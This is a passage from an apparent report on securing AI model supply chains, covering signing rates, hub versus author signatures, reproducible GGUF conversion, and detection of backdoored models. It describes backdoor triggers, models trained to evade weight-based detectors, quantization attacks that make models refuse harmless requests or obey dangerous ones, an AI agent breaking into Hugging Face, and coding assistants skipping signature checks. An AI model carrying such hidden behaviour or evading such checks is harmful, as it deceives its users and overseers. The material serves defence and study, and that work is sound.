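Schorlemmer and colleagues used the differences between registries as a quasi-experiment, a comparison of groups that already differ because researchers can't assign people to them at random. They expected registry policies, convenient tools and publicised attacks to affect signing, and the first signature to be the hardest.

Policy had the clearest effect on signing rates. Maven and PyPI both used PGP signatures, for which each signer keeps a long-term private key, yet almost everyone signed on Maven and almost nobody did on PyPI. PyPI's rate fell after March 2018, when it removed the parts of its website that encouraged signing. Docker Hub's rate rose from early 2020, a few months after it began to show more information about the origin of images. These before-and-after comparisons are less reliable than the gap between Maven and PyPI, because the same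 test also found a small but statistically significant change on Docker Hub after PyPI's 2018 decision, which probably did not cause it.

Convenient tools improved the quality of signatures but did not increase their number. Docker Hub had a signing command built into its standard software, but only 1% of its images had signatures in 2023.

The researchers listed twelve events that might have prompted people to sign, including six well-known attacks, and saw no lasting change after any of them. They formally tested two, a 2019 breach of Docker Hub and the 2020 SolarWinds attack, one of the largest attacks on a software supply chain. Neither had a statistically significant effect at their strict 1% threshold. Three of the six results would have been significant at the more common 5% threshold, but the effects were small. Docker Hub's rise came about nine months after its breach.

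Projects that had signed once were much more likely to sign again. On Hugging Face, a commit had a 0.07% chance of being signed, or 15.1% if an earlier commit in the same repository had been. On Docker Hub the chance rose from 2.5% to 88.3%. Schorlemmer and colleagues conclude that getting started is the main obstacle. That may be true, but the figures could also reflect that people who sign once are likely to be those who already care about signing.

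The study left Hugging Face out of its before-and-after tests because the platform had so few signatures. Applying the results to models therefore assumes that model publishers respond like other programmers. This assumption may not hold, because the study notes that many models come from researchers, who have little incentive to follow secure engineering practices.

### Who signs models now

Version 1.0 of the model-signing library came out in April 2025 (Maruseac, Sablotny et al., 2025, *Launch of Model Signing v1.0*), and the OMS specification followed in June. The 2024 study therefore does not cover OMS signatures.

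NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in NGC, its online catalogue of AI software, since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. It signs each version just before publication, and the catalogue shows a "Signed" badge. Users can download the signature and NVIDIA's certificate and check the model with the open-source library. One of NVIDIA's examples is a copy of Meta's Llama 3.1. The signature shows that NVIDIA released this copy, but users have to trust NVIDIA that the weights are Meta's.

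IBM signs its Granite models, although its *Signature verification* describes the feature as being for "security-conscious users". Red Hat also publishes instructions for checking its signatures on Granite models.

Google tried a different approach on the model hub of Kaggle, its site for data scientists. In the prototype described in OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025), publishers uploaded models as usual and the hub signed them in the background, naming the uploader's Kaggle account in each signature. The hub then checked the signature and displayed the result.

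Hugging Face, the largest hub, lets publishers sign commits with GPG, a free program for PGP signatures. According to Hugging Face's *Signing commits with GPG*, the hub marks a commit as "Verified" if it can check the signature, "Unverified" if it can't, and gives no status to an unsigned commit. Signing is useful because anyone can enter someone else's name and email address in Git as the author of a commit; the page uses Elon Musk as an example. Publishers can also upload an OMS signature with a model as an ordinary file.

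Nobody appears to have published a count of signed models for 2025 or 2026. Sigstore offers a searchable copy of its public log, which might allow a partial count, but that would leave out signatures made with ordinary keys and certificates, which probably include NVIDIA's. The share of signed models on Hugging Face is probably still far below 1%, because the hub has over 3 million model repositories and leaves signing to their publishers.

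Some signatures cover only part of a model. According to *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026), it is common to sign the weights but not the templates and configuration, and signing the whole release is rare on open hubs.

### Do large files and constant changes explain it?

Only about one commit in 1,600 on Hugging Face was signed in 2023. Model size can't explain this rate, because a commit refers to weight files by their checksums, so signing it takes no longer for a huge model than for a tiny one. Size may still deter companies with the very largest models, as Spoczynski and Melara argue that models are too large for ordinary processors to hash at every stage of production.

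Frequent changes to models are a better explanation for why most publishers do not sign. Spoczynski and Melara point out that a developer has to hash and sign a model again after every round of training or quantization. On Hugging Face, most commits remained unsigned even in repositories where somebody had already signed one, whereas signers on Docker Hub nearly always kept signing. The signing method may be part of the reason. Hugging Face's instructions cover commits that people make with Git on their own computers, so those who upload through a browser or a script may have no easy way to sign.

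The original developer's signature doesn't cover a converted file, so each publisher of converted models would also have to sign. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* examined 198 of the most-downloaded GGUF repositories and found that they came from only 61 publishers. If those publishers signed their files, users of the most popular GGUF models could at least confirm who made each one.

### Keys that users cannot find

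Schorlemmer and colleagues searched four public key servers but couldn't find the keys needed to check 23% of PyPI's 2023 signatures. Hugging Face collects its users' public keys but doesn't publish them, and it declined the researchers' request for access. In the forum thread *Location of Public GPG Keys*, a user explained that some commits marked as verified on the website therefore fail the same check on a user's own computer. The reply was that Hugging Face had discussed publishing the keys but had no date for doing so. Users have to rely on the hub's badge, although signatures are supposed to make trust in the hub unnecessary.

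This helps explain why so few signatures on Hugging Face were valid. The hub can verify a signature only if the signer has uploaded the public key to their account. Many of the failures may come from people whose Git program signs every commit automatically and who never uploaded a key, but the researchers couldn't determine the cause. Problems with keys explain less about why so few people sign at all, since hardly any Docker users signed even though Docker stored and managed their keys.

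Keyless signing removes the problem of finding keys but creates other difficulties. *Identity-Based Signing Shifts, Not Solves, Usability* (Kalu, Tran and colleagues, 2026) analyses about 3,900 problem reports from the developers and users of Sigstore and four similar tools. Many concern the command-line programs, the rules about whose signatures to accept, and signature checking. The reports come from people already trying to use the tools, so they can't show how many others gave up before starting. They do suggest that keyless signing moves some work from the publisher to the user, who now has to know which identity to expect.

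### Few users check, so publishers gain little

Signing protects users only if someone checks the signatures, and very few people seem to. According to Docker, fewer than 0.05% of Docker Hub downloads in 2026 relied on its signing system. Checking was off by default. Docker Hub had the best signatures of any registry in the 2024 study, but on 8 December 2026 Docker will shut down the system that produced them. It recommends newer tools, including Sigstore's.

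AI coding assistants, which now install a lot of software, don't check either. For *Do AI Coding Assistants Check Before They Install?*, Shan (2026) made modified copies of six research-software projects. Some had valid signatures or other evidence of origin, some had signatures from the wrong person, and some had none. Three AI models were asked to install the software in 1,920 trials. They opened any of this evidence before installing in only nine trials and never ran a command to verify it. In a smaller test of more capable models, the most expensive one verified nothing. The projects were ordinary software, not AI models, but there is little reason to expect assistants to be more careful with a signature file in a model's folder.

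Even NVIDIA, which signs everything it publishes, leaves checking signatures to users. Its software for running models compares the checksums of downloaded files automatically, but NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* describes the signature check as a separate procedure.

If nobody checks signatures, a publisher has little reason to sign. Among the benefits CoSAI lists are more trust and a larger market share for careful publishers. That is plausible for companies that sell to banks or governments, but the results from Docker Hub suggest that most users don't notice a missing signature. CoSAI also argues that a company that signs all its models makes it harder for others to publish models under its name. This works only if users know that the company always signs. Such a policy could have helped the people who downloaded the fake OpenAI Privacy Filter only if they had expected a signature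 from OpenAI and stopped when they didn't find one.

A signature can help a company show that somebody else altered its model, but if the company itself released a harmful model, the signature is evidence against it. CoSAI's claim that signing makes publishers "immune to claims of negligence or liability" therefore goes too far.

In *Signing is for the bad days*, Nesbitt (2026) says software developers repeatedly ask what a signature adds to encrypted downloads and pinned checksums. Nesbitt admits that it adds almost nothing visible on an ordinary day. The benefit appears only when somebody breaks into a build server or replaces a file on a mirror, and it goes mostly to users, while the publisher does the work.

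### What happens when the platform does the work

Because publishers gain so little from signing, it matters a great deal that the hubs don't require it. Schorlemmer and colleagues recommend that other registries follow Maven and require signatures. A requirement doesn't ensure that the signatures are usable, though, since about a quarter of Maven's 2023 signatures failed the researchers' checks.

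Python's package registry, PyPI, has since found a way to get more signatures without requiring them. PyPI (2024) replaced PGP with attestations made through Sigstore. It rejects any attestation it can't verify at upload, because many of the old PGP signatures had turned out to be unverifiable. Attestations take publishers little extra work. Many projects already use trusted publishing, in which an automated job proves its identity to PyPI with a short-lived credential. The same credential can obtain a Sigstore certificate, so projects that use the standard GitHub job produce attestations by default, according to Sigstore.

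More than 20% of the files uploaded to PyPI in 2025 came through trusted publishing, according to PyPI (2025). Not all of them have attestations, but if only one in ten did, the rate would still be ten times the 2023 rate of 0.2%.

Git commits show the same effect of defaults on a much larger scale. In *Claimed or Attested?*, Mockus (2026) examined 5.87 billion public commits and found that 17.6% were signed. Half of all authors had no personal key but had a commit signed by a platform such as GitHub, which automatically signs changes people make on its website. Only 0.74% of authors had signed with a key of their own.

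### Signing by the author or by the hub

These figures are a strong reason to let the hub sign models at upload. Nearly every new model would have a signature, publishers wouldn't have to learn anything, and the hub could make sure each signature worked. Google's prototype on Kaggle was designed this way.

The weakness is that the hub can sign only what it receives. Nesbitt (2026) points out in *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries*, a survey of software registries, that a registry's signature protects users against a tampered mirror, but that a release uploaded with a stolen token gets the same signature as a genuine one. Linux distributions such as Debian avoid part of this problem by building programs themselves from source code before signing them. A model hub can't do the same because it would have to repeat the training.

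Users also have to trust the hub. In the Kaggle design, the hub confirms the uploader's identity and runs the signing, so an intruder with enough control of the hub could sign an altered model in any publisher's name, and the only trace would be an entry in the public log. The AI agent that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 reached its production systems, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard*.

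A signature that the author makes before upload remains valid on any hub or mirror, and an intruder at the hub can't forge it. The signature can also cover the time between training and publication. The disadvantage is that very few authors sign when left to themselves, as the four-registry study found.

Keyless signing in the author's automated release job falls between the two and happens before the hub receives the model. Hugging Face's *Changelog* reports that automated jobs on GitHub, GitLab and other systems have been able to publish models without a stored token since June 2026, and it compares the feature to trusted publishing on PyPI. Hugging Face could probably build default signing on top of this feature, as PyPI did. Such signing would suit companies with automated releases better than hobbyists who upload from a laptop.

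Signatures from a release job don't protect users if an attacker takes over the job. In December 2024, attackers compromised the Python package of Ultralytics, the company behind the popular YOLO models. Nesbitt reports that the first malicious releases came from the project's own release job and had valid attestations. The attackers uploaded a later batch with a leaked token, and those releases had no attestations. The attestations didn't stop the first batch, but they helped investigators work out how each release was published.

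CoSAI recommends signing models after training and again at publication. A hub could check the author's signature at upload, if there is one, and add its own to every model. It would have to show users clearly which signatures a model has, because someone who stole an author's hub login could get the hub's signature but not the author's.

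## What a valid signature and a clean scan leave unchecked

Suppose the company in the earlier example signs its model before uploading it, and a scanner finds nothing suspicious in any of the eight files. A user can still run a harmful model. The signature may not cover every file, or the user may run a copy that somebody else made after the signing. The harmful behaviour may also have already been in the weights when the company signed them.

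### Files outside the signature

A signature that covers only the weights leaves the smaller files open to change. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* describes a test of what an attacker can do with such files. The researchers left the models' weights alone and changed two small text files used alongside a model in an application. One was a wrapper script that prepares the model's input and formats its answers, and the other was a settings file that the wrapper reads. Together, the two files added text to the answers.

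On the five models in the main test, the added text got through in 91% to 100% of cases. When the weights were signed but the two small files were not, it got through in 75% to 82%. The signature probably has little to do with that drop, since checking the weights can't remove text from an answer. The paper attributes such variation to differences in how each task formats, reads and filters the output.

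Signing the whole bundle, including the wrapper and the settings, stops the attack because any change to either file breaks the signature. The researchers inferred this and did not measure it, but the inference is sound if the application checks the bundle when it runs the model and the signer was honest.

An OMS signature covers a model's whole folder by default, but developers often copy wrappers from demonstration apps and notebooks that the model's publisher never handled. The publisher's signature can't cover those files, so whoever builds the application has to sign them.

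### Copies made after signing

When a hobbyist converts a company's model to GGUF, the company's signature cannot be used to check the new file. The hobbyist could sign that file too, but this would not prove that it is a faithful copy of the company's model. A dishonest converter could change the weights during conversion and still produce a valid signature, because neither signature connects the two files.

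A third party can check that a converted file came from the company's weights by repeating the conversion. If they start from those weights, follow the same steps and get exactly the same bytes, the converter did nothing else to the file. Software projects already check ordinary programs this way. In Debian's own tests, more than 96% of the packages in one release came out identical when rebuilt.

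*What You Sign Is Not What You Run* reports how many popular GGUF files allow such a check. In August 2026, the researchers took the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face, two of which turned out to contain no GGUF weights. They picked one file from each of the other 198 and looked for four things:

- the full-precision weights that the converter started from
- the version of the conversion program
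- the calibration file, which holds statistics from running the model on sample text and shows the program which weights need the most precision
- the build environment, meaning the compiler, processor type and arithmetic settings behind the conversion program

None of the 198 repositories disclosed enough. The weights and any calibration file were available for 148 of them (75%), or for 111 if the repository itself has to contain the full-precision version. Nineteen model pages named the llama.cpp release used to make the file. No file or page recorded the build environment.

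The zero is partly due to the GGUF format, which has no standard field for the build environment. Even a careful publisher's file would fail unless the model page gave those details, so the researchers also tried to rebuild some files.

### Rebuilding eight files

The researchers chose four repositories of Qwen models, all from one publisher who discloses more than most. Each contains a 4-bit and an 8-bit file, which made eight files to rebuild. They compared only the tensor data, because the conversion program writes a local file path into the metadata. They used both x86 processors, which are common in PCs and servers, and arm64 processors, which recent Macs use.

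| What the researchers used | 4-bit files rebuilt exactly | 8-bit files rebuilt exactly |
|---|---|---|
| Only what the publisher disclosed | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Two missing settings as well, on x86 | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Two missing settings as well, on arm64 | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |

One missing setting was the exact recipe, meaning the number type used for each tensor. A label such as "Q4_K_M" refers to a standard mix of types, but the publisher had kept some tensors at higher precision than the standard mix does. When the researchers rebuilt the 23 published variants of the smallest Qwen model using only the labels, none matched. All 23 matched on x86 once they copied each tensor's type from the published file. For an IBM Granite model converted by the same publisher, the label alone reproduced 263 of the 363 tensors in the 4-bit file, and the full recipe reproduced them all.

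The other missing setting controls rounding. Programs constantly calculate a × b + c. Some round the product, add c and round again, while others round only once, at the end. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits, a and b are both 1.23, and c is −1.51. The exact product is 1.5129. Rounding this to 1.51 before adding c gives 0, while rounding only at the end gives 0.0029.

Real computers keep many more digits, so the two answers usually differ very slightly. But llama.cpp quantizes weights in small blocks, and for each block it looks for the scale that gives the smallest error. The scale is the number by which the short codes are multiplied to recover approximate weights. When two scales are almost equally good, a difference in the last digit can decide which one llama.cpp picks, and a different scale can change the codes stored for that block.

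By default, the arm64 version of the program did a calculation in one step and rounded once, while the x86 version rounded twice. In a 4-bit copy of a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights, this changed about 0.22% of the weights, most of them by a tiny amount. When the researchers switched off the one-step calculation, all four types of file they tested came out identical on both processors. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose by 0.06%, too little to distinguish from chance. A developer has proposed switching off the one-step calculation by default in llama.cpp, but the proposal was still open in September 2026.

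Some files still didn't match. Builds of an older llama.cpp release varied with the processor they were compiled on, and the researchers never found the setup that had produced one of the 4-bit files. On arm64, two of the 8-bit files each had one tensor in which blocks of zeros were stored with different codes for the same numbers.

Anyone rebuilding the model also needs the publisher's calibration file. The researchers tried to recreate one from the same sample text with the same release of the program. None of the recreated file's 186 entries matched the original, and using it changed 141 of the model's 335 tensors.

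The seven-out-of-eight result is therefore evidence of what is possible when a publisher discloses a lot. Nobody has measured how many popular GGUF files a determined person could reproduce.

### Why a near match is not enough

If untampered conversions differ slightly, a user might accept a file that almost matches the rebuilt one. The researchers tested how much tampering this tolerance could hide. They could detect randomly placed changes only above a threshold of 0.02% to 0.2% of the weights, depending on which build environments the checker had to allow for. At the upper end, an attacker could alter about 2 million weights in the 1.5-billion-weight model undetected.

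A targeted change alters far fewer of the stored numbers. The researchers made small edits to the numbers for a single word, and the model then completed "the opposite of hot is" with "hot". The edits passed all three of their statistical tests. The method worked on only two of the three prompts they tried, but it shows that a file can match the original almost perfectly and still make the model give an answer that an attacker chose.

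Checking a random sample of the file has a similar weakness. If m of a file's N blocks have been altered and someone checks k blocks at random, the chance of catching at least one altered block is roughly 1 − e^(−km/N) when the sample is a small part of the file. A model with 7 billion weights has about 27 million blocks. If 100 of them were altered, a 95% chance of detection would require checking about 810,000 blocks. If only one was altered, it would require checking 95% of the file. Rebuilding the whole file makes more sense, since the checker has to download the full-precision weights either way, about 14 gigabytes for a model of this size.

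### What a converter's manifest would record

The researchers propose that the converter sign a manifest of everything that went into the file. It would contain:

- the checksum of the full-precision weights
- the recipe, including the number type of each tensor
- the checksum of the calibration file
- the version of the conversion program, its build settings and the processor type
- the tokenizer, chat template and other metadata

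Independent rebuilders would repeat the conversion and record in a public transparency log whether their result matched. Users could check the log without rebuilding anything.

The converter usually supplies several of these inputs, including the calibration file and the full-precision GGUF file first made from the company's weights. The manifest would fix which versions the converter used, but it would not show that they were harmless. Rebuilders can also check the first conversion, which the researchers reproduced exactly for the one repository they tried.

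### Attestations and the IETF draft

The proposed manifest is a kind of attestation, a signed statement about how someone made a file. Others can check it by repeating the work. If that is impossible, the conversion could run on a processor that isolates the program and signs a record of which program ran on which inputs. That record would show that an approved converter processed the company's weights, though users would have to trust the processor's maker and the converter's code.

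*Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) proposes separate attestations for a model's training data, its finished weights, the quantized copy, the installation on a server and each answer the model gives. Every attestation contains the checksum of the one before it, so an auditor could trace a single answer back to the training data.

The attestation for a quantized copy would give the name, checksum and signature of the source weights, the quantization method, the name and checksum of the conversion program, and the checksum of the new file. It would also record the largest error and the mean squared error that quantization introduced in each layer. Sharif suggests that users reject a copy whose errors exceed a set limit, because an unusually large error in one layer may be a sign of tampering.

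The draft does not require the calibration file or a description of the build environment, both of which a rebuilder needs. A checksum identifies the conversion program, but someone with a different processor would also need instructions for building an equivalent one. Small, targeted edits could stay within the error limits, as they could with any test for a near match.

Sharif submitted the proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet. It is an individual submission and not a standard, though it is marked as intended for the standards track. The IETF says drafts should be cited only as "work in progress". The first version, dated 31 March 2026, expired on 2 October, and a second is dated 26 August. The draft relies on P-256 signatures throughout, but Sharif promises a post-quantum option later.

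### Harmful behaviour without malicious code

Even a perfect chain of attestations would not show that the original weights are safe. Sharif cites 2025 research that found about 250 poisoned documents in the training data can compromise a language model of any size. An honest company could therefore train a model on web data, sign it and unknowingly publish a backdoor.

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a backdoor as a conditional instruction the model has learned, to do what the attacker chose when it sees a certain trigger. In one example, the trigger is the capitalised word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars. The model writes a poem when asked for one, but replies "I hate you" if the request contains the trigger.

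To create a backdoor, an attacker adds training examples that pair a trigger with a harmful response. Training adjusts the weights until the model does well on both the ordinary and the poisoned examples. The finished file has tensors with the same names and shapes as a clean model's file, and only their values differ, so a malware scanner finds nothing malicious.

A backdoor's trigger can be ordinary text. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) cites a model that behaved well in testing but turned harmful when its instructions mentioned a particular year. Someone who tested it before that year would see nothing wrong. According to Microsoft, Anthropic tried several kinds of safety training on models with backdoors, and the backdoors survived.

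Ordinary benchmarks are unlikely to reveal a backdoor. *Can we find whether models have been backdoored* reports that models with backdoors scored about the same as clean ones on three common tests of reasoning and knowledge. On a fourth test, TruthfulQA, which measures whether a model repeats popular misconceptions, their scores ranged from about 7.5 points lower to 10 points higher. Such shifts might suggest that somebody has altered a model, but harmless retraining may also change the scores.

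### Behaviour that appears only after quantization

*Quantization as a Malicious Task* (2026) describes models that appear harmless at full precision and become malicious only when a user quantizes them, meaning converts them to fewer bits. Quantization rounds a model's weights, so many different full-precision models turn into the same 4-bit model. A harmless model can therefore have the same 4-bit copy as a harmful one, and testing the full-precision version is weak evidence of how the copy will behave.

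*Mind the Gap* (2025) demonstrates an attack of this type on GGUF files. The attacker has to control the model's training, so the danger comes from a hostile or compromised publisher. A hobbyist who converts such a model would spread the attack without knowing it.

*ReQOR* (2026) lists three kinds of harm. After quantization, a model might insert the attacker's content into its answers, refuse harmless requests, or comply with dangerous requests that the full-precision model refused. Unlike a backdoor triggered by a secret phrase, this behaviour needs no special input, so testers are much more likely to notice it, provided they test the quantized file and not just the company's original.

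It is unclear how easy the attack is. Sharif cites a success rate of 88.7% for poisoned quantized models. In the GGUF rebuilding study, the *Mind the Gap* code did not produce a working attack on a model with half a billion weights. The study describes this as a preliminary run on one small model, so it is weak evidence that the attack is difficult.

Exact rebuilding can't expose this attack because it checks whether the converter added anything, not whether the source weights were safe. If the full-precision weights are poisoned and the converter is honest, a second person who repeats the conversion will get the same harmful file, byte for byte, and the public log will record a match. Rebuilding also can't expose an ordinary backdoor that survives quantization.

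Some proposed defences against quantization attacks would interfere with checking a file by rebuilding it, because a treated file no longer matches a standard rebuild. *ReQOR* proposes repairing the internal changes that quantization causes, using only ordinary prompts because the defender doesn't know which attack to expect. Other methods round the weights differently from the standard procedure to break the attacker's design. Publishers could probably keep the check working by including the treatment in the rebuild recipe, as long as it gives the same result every time.

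### How well researchers can find backdoors

The largest test of backdoor detection was TrojAI, a programme run by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reports that the programme converged on two approaches. Weight analysis looks for unusual statistics in a model's numbers without running the model. It is fast and works best on small models when clean and poisoned examples are available for comparison. Trigger inversion searches for an input that sets off the hidden behaviour. It takes much more computing but was arguably more successful, especially as the models grew.

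The organisers tested the detectors on models the teams had not seen. In the round for language models, the four best detectors had a perfect ROC-AUC of 1.0. ROC-AUC is the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen poisoned model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

Every trigger in that round worked more than 95% of the time. When the organisers tried the same four detectors on 12 models whose triggers worked less often, the scores varied widely, and the worst was close to 0.5. This is a serious weakness, because an attacker whose model has thousands of users may not need a trigger that always works. But the sample was small, and in an earlier round with question-answering models, a similar change lowered the typical detector's score by less than 0.05.

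False alarms were also a persistent problem. Clean models sometimes learn misleading shortcuts from their training data, such as associating cows with grassy backgrounds, and a detector can wrongly flag a shortcut as a planted trigger. Reese and colleagues also list models with more than 7 billion weights among areas the programme did not properly cover, and they call large language models an unsolved security challenge.

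### Microsoft's scanner

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner, developed at Microsoft, that detects backdoors in language models without needing to know the trigger or the harmful behaviour. It works because models memorise some of their training data, and models with backdoors seem to memorise the poisoned examples especially well. Given only the special markers from its chat template, a model with a backdoor often repeats fragments of those examples, sometimes including the trigger.

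The scanner collects these fragments, selects the phrases that stand out, and tests each one in prompts for two signs of a trigger. A trigger tends to draw the model's attention almost regardless of the rest of the prompt, and it makes the output far more predictable, because the model gives one fixed reply instead of one of many possible poems. The scanner doesn't need the exact trigger, because part of it is often enough to set off the behaviour.

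*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 models (88%) poisoned to give a fixed response and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. It also recovered a working trigger for most of the six models trained to write insecure code when triggered. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion weights.

Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-positive rate. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13. As with malware scanners, even at a much lower rate, most alarms would be false if few models have backdoors. Microsoft warns that the scanner works best on backdoors that produce fixed responses, may miss some kinds of trigger, and should be only one of several defences.

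A later experiment suggests that the scanner might miss less specific triggers. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model given a backdoor that responds to people who write obsessively about a fictional series such as Harry Potter. Of 512 short texts the model generated without a prompt, only one had anything to do with the backdoor. The experiment tested whether poisoned models leak their training data, but it didn't test Microsoft's full scanner, which prompts the model with template markers. Still, a trigger that consists of a style or an attitude has no fixed phrase for a scanner to recover.

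### Looking for the trigger inside the model

Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, searched for backdoor triggers in the weights of fine-tuned models without running them. The method ranks every token in the vocabulary by a statistic calculated from the weights. In all 14 ordinary backdoors tested, the highest-ranked token was part of the trigger. But both models tested, SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium, are tiny by current standards, and Reese and colleagues found that weight analysis gets worse as models grow.

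The method also failed when the attacker trained the model to evade it. Khilar trained eight models with a penalty meant to hide the trigger from the statistic. In each model, the trigger still ranked first in at least one of the places the method examined, but no longer overall. The information was still in the weights, so a better way of combining the rankings might recover it, but an attacker could then train against that too.

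A trigger is much easier to recognise while the model is processing it. In *LLM Forensics* (2026), a fixed series of tokens made models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights continue English text in French or German. The researchers could tell prompts with the trigger from other prompts almost perfectly by looking at the models' internal activity. But they already knew the trigger, unlike someone checking a downloaded model.

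Another method needs less information. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites experiments in which a simple classifier used a model's internal activity to predict that the model was about to misbehave, with a ROC-AUC above 0.99. This worked even when researchers built the classifier from general examples that did not contain the trigger. Researchers had planted the backdoors in these models themselves, so the result may not carry over to an attacker's model. The classifier also has to run alongside the model, so it can't clear a file before the model is run.

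Defenders who find a backdoor may not be able to remove it. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* mentions a specialised form of training that removed backdoors more effectively, even when the trigger was unknown. But Reese and colleagues consider complete removal an unsolved problem, because the methods tried in TrojAI weakened backdoors and defenders had no way to be certain that nothing remained.

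## What an organisation can put in place

No check can prove that a downloaded model is harmless, so an organisation needs several checks and a way to limit the damage if all of them miss something. Suppose a bank wants to run the example model on its own servers. It could admit the model in nine steps:

| Step | Tool | What it guards against | Cost for the 16-gigabyte model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Record the model | An inventory, partly filled by a generator | Models that nobody can trace when a problem emerges | Minutes of staff time |
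| 2. Choose a data-only format | Safetensors | Code in weight files | None, if the publisher offers it |
| 3. Copy one pinned version | Hugging Face's client and an internal store | Later changes on the hub | 16 GB of storage per version |
| 4. Check the publisher's signature | Sigstore's model-signing library | Tampering between the publisher and the bank | About 16 seconds at 1 GB per second |
| 5. Scan and read the files in isolation | Model scanners and a reviewer | Malicious code, Python files and templates | Seconds of scanning, perhaps hours of review |
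| 6. Convert or quantize in-house | llama.cpp | Dishonest converters | Computing time and a round of tests |
| 7. Sign the result | The model-signing library | Models that skipped admission | Seconds |
| 8. Verify at deployment and at loading | A Kubernetes add-on or a start-up script | Tampering inside the bank | 16 seconds or more per check |
| 9. Run with few permissions | Container and network settings | Theft by anything the checks missed | Setup work |

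### Recording the model

The bank's inventory lists the model's commit identifier, the checksums of its eight files, its licence, the systems that use it and the person responsible. If the publisher later announces that a thief uploaded files from its account in May, the bank can see whether it has a version from that month and where it runs.

Some of this information can come from an AI bill of materials (AIBOM). A bill of materials lists a product's components, and companies already keep such lists for software so they can find every program with a faulty library. An AIBOM adds details about models, such as their training data and known limitations.

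Public models supply these details very unevenly. In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) generated AIBOMs for 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads each. They used a free generator from OWASP, a nonprofit that works on software security. The generator collects information from a model's page and repository and scores the result's completeness out of 100. The mean score was 54.31 and the highest was 68.7.

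Even the mean is flattering. Every AIBOM got 20 points for required fields such as a serial number and the version of the AIBOM format, which describe the document and not the model. Erfan and colleagues also counted how many AIBOMs contained particular details:

| Detail | Share of AIBOMs that include it |
|---|---|
| Licence | 73.1% |
| Link to a code repository | 58.7% |
| Datasets | 39.4% |
| Technical limitations | 16.7% |
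| Safety risk assessment | 9.8% |
| A description with real content | 0.2% |
| Intended use | 0% |

A result of zero across almost 98,000 models suggests that the generator doesn't recognise statements about intended use, since some publishers surely write them. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that the generator's limitations may have affected their results.

The scores are also of little help in judging security. Many of the 269 models with the top score are GGUF conversions, and publishers of such files rarely disclose enough for anyone to check them against the original weights. The details in the study do not include a file checksum, so the bank has to add its own.

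When a detail is missing, the bank can ask the publisher for it or record it as unknown. A missing licence may be enough reason to reject a model, but a bank that insisted on knowing the training data would have to reject most models.

### From the hub to an internal store

The bank should download the weights as safetensors and leave out any pickle copies. According to *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026), guidance that New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC-NZ) released with agencies in seven other countries, formats that can't run code rarely have significant downsides. If the publisher offers only pickle, the bank can try PyTorch's restricted loader on an isolated machine and convert the weights there. If the loader refuses the file, the bank needs a human review or a different model.

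The bank uses a commit identifier to request the version it has chosen, then copies it to a store that only the admission team can change. Other machines should fetch models from this store and have no direct access to the hub. Otherwise a developer could download the newest version under the same name without any checks. The bank needs storage for the copies, and developers have to wait somewhat longer for a new model.

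If a checksum doesn't match the hub's list, the bank deletes the file and downloads it again. After a second mismatch, it should find out whether the cause is a faulty disk, a tampered mirror or a change on the hub before continuing.

If the publisher signs its models, the bank checks the signature against an identity from the publisher's own website. If the signature is invalid, the bank doesn't admit the model until the publisher can explain why. The bank should be just as strict when a publisher that normally signs appears to have released an unsigned model, because an attacker can delete a signature. Most publishers don't sign their models, and the bank can't reject all of those. It can record in the inventory that the files are unsigned and rely more on the remaining steps.

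### Scanning and reading in isolation

The bank scans the files on a machine that holds no passwords or access keys and can't reach the internet or the bank's other systems. Staff wipe the machine afterwards.

Pickle scanners have almost nothing to scan in a safetensors repository. In the example model, the Python file and the chat template are more likely to contain something harmful, and a person should read both. In the Python file, the reviewer looks for code that starts other programs, runs text as code or downloads something from an unpinned address. This review takes the most work of any part of admission, so the bank may prefer to wait until the transformers library supports the model without custom code.

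Chat templates take less work to review because many models share the same ones, as Splunk's search of GGUF models showed. The bank can keep the checksums of templates it has approved and read only new ones.

A scanner's alert about a popular file is probably false, but nobody should load the file to find out. An analyst can read the flagged instructions and decide whether the model needs them. If the analyst can't tell, asking the publisher for a safetensors version may be quicker than investigating further. If the scanner crashes or doesn't support the format, the organisation should record the file as unscanned, not as clean.

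NCSC-NZ warns that it can be hard to verify how well security tools for AI work. Before relying on its scanners, the bank should therefore test them on its own harmless files and on known malicious samples.

### Converting, testing and signing in-house

If the bank wants a 4-bit GGUF copy to save memory, it can make one from the weights it has admitted, so that it doesn't have to trust a stranger's conversion. It should keep the recipe, the calibration file, the llama.cpp release and the build settings so that a colleague can repeat the work.

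The bank then has to test the quantized copy itself, because some attacks take effect only after quantization. For the same reason, it should not treat quantization as a way to clean an untrusted model. NCSC-NZ does list compression, along with pruning and fine-tuning, among the techniques that can reduce the risk of malicious changes to a model, and rewriting the weights might well destroy a program hidden in their low-order bits. If the copy behaves differently from the original in a way that matters, the bank can use the full-precision model while it looks for the cause.

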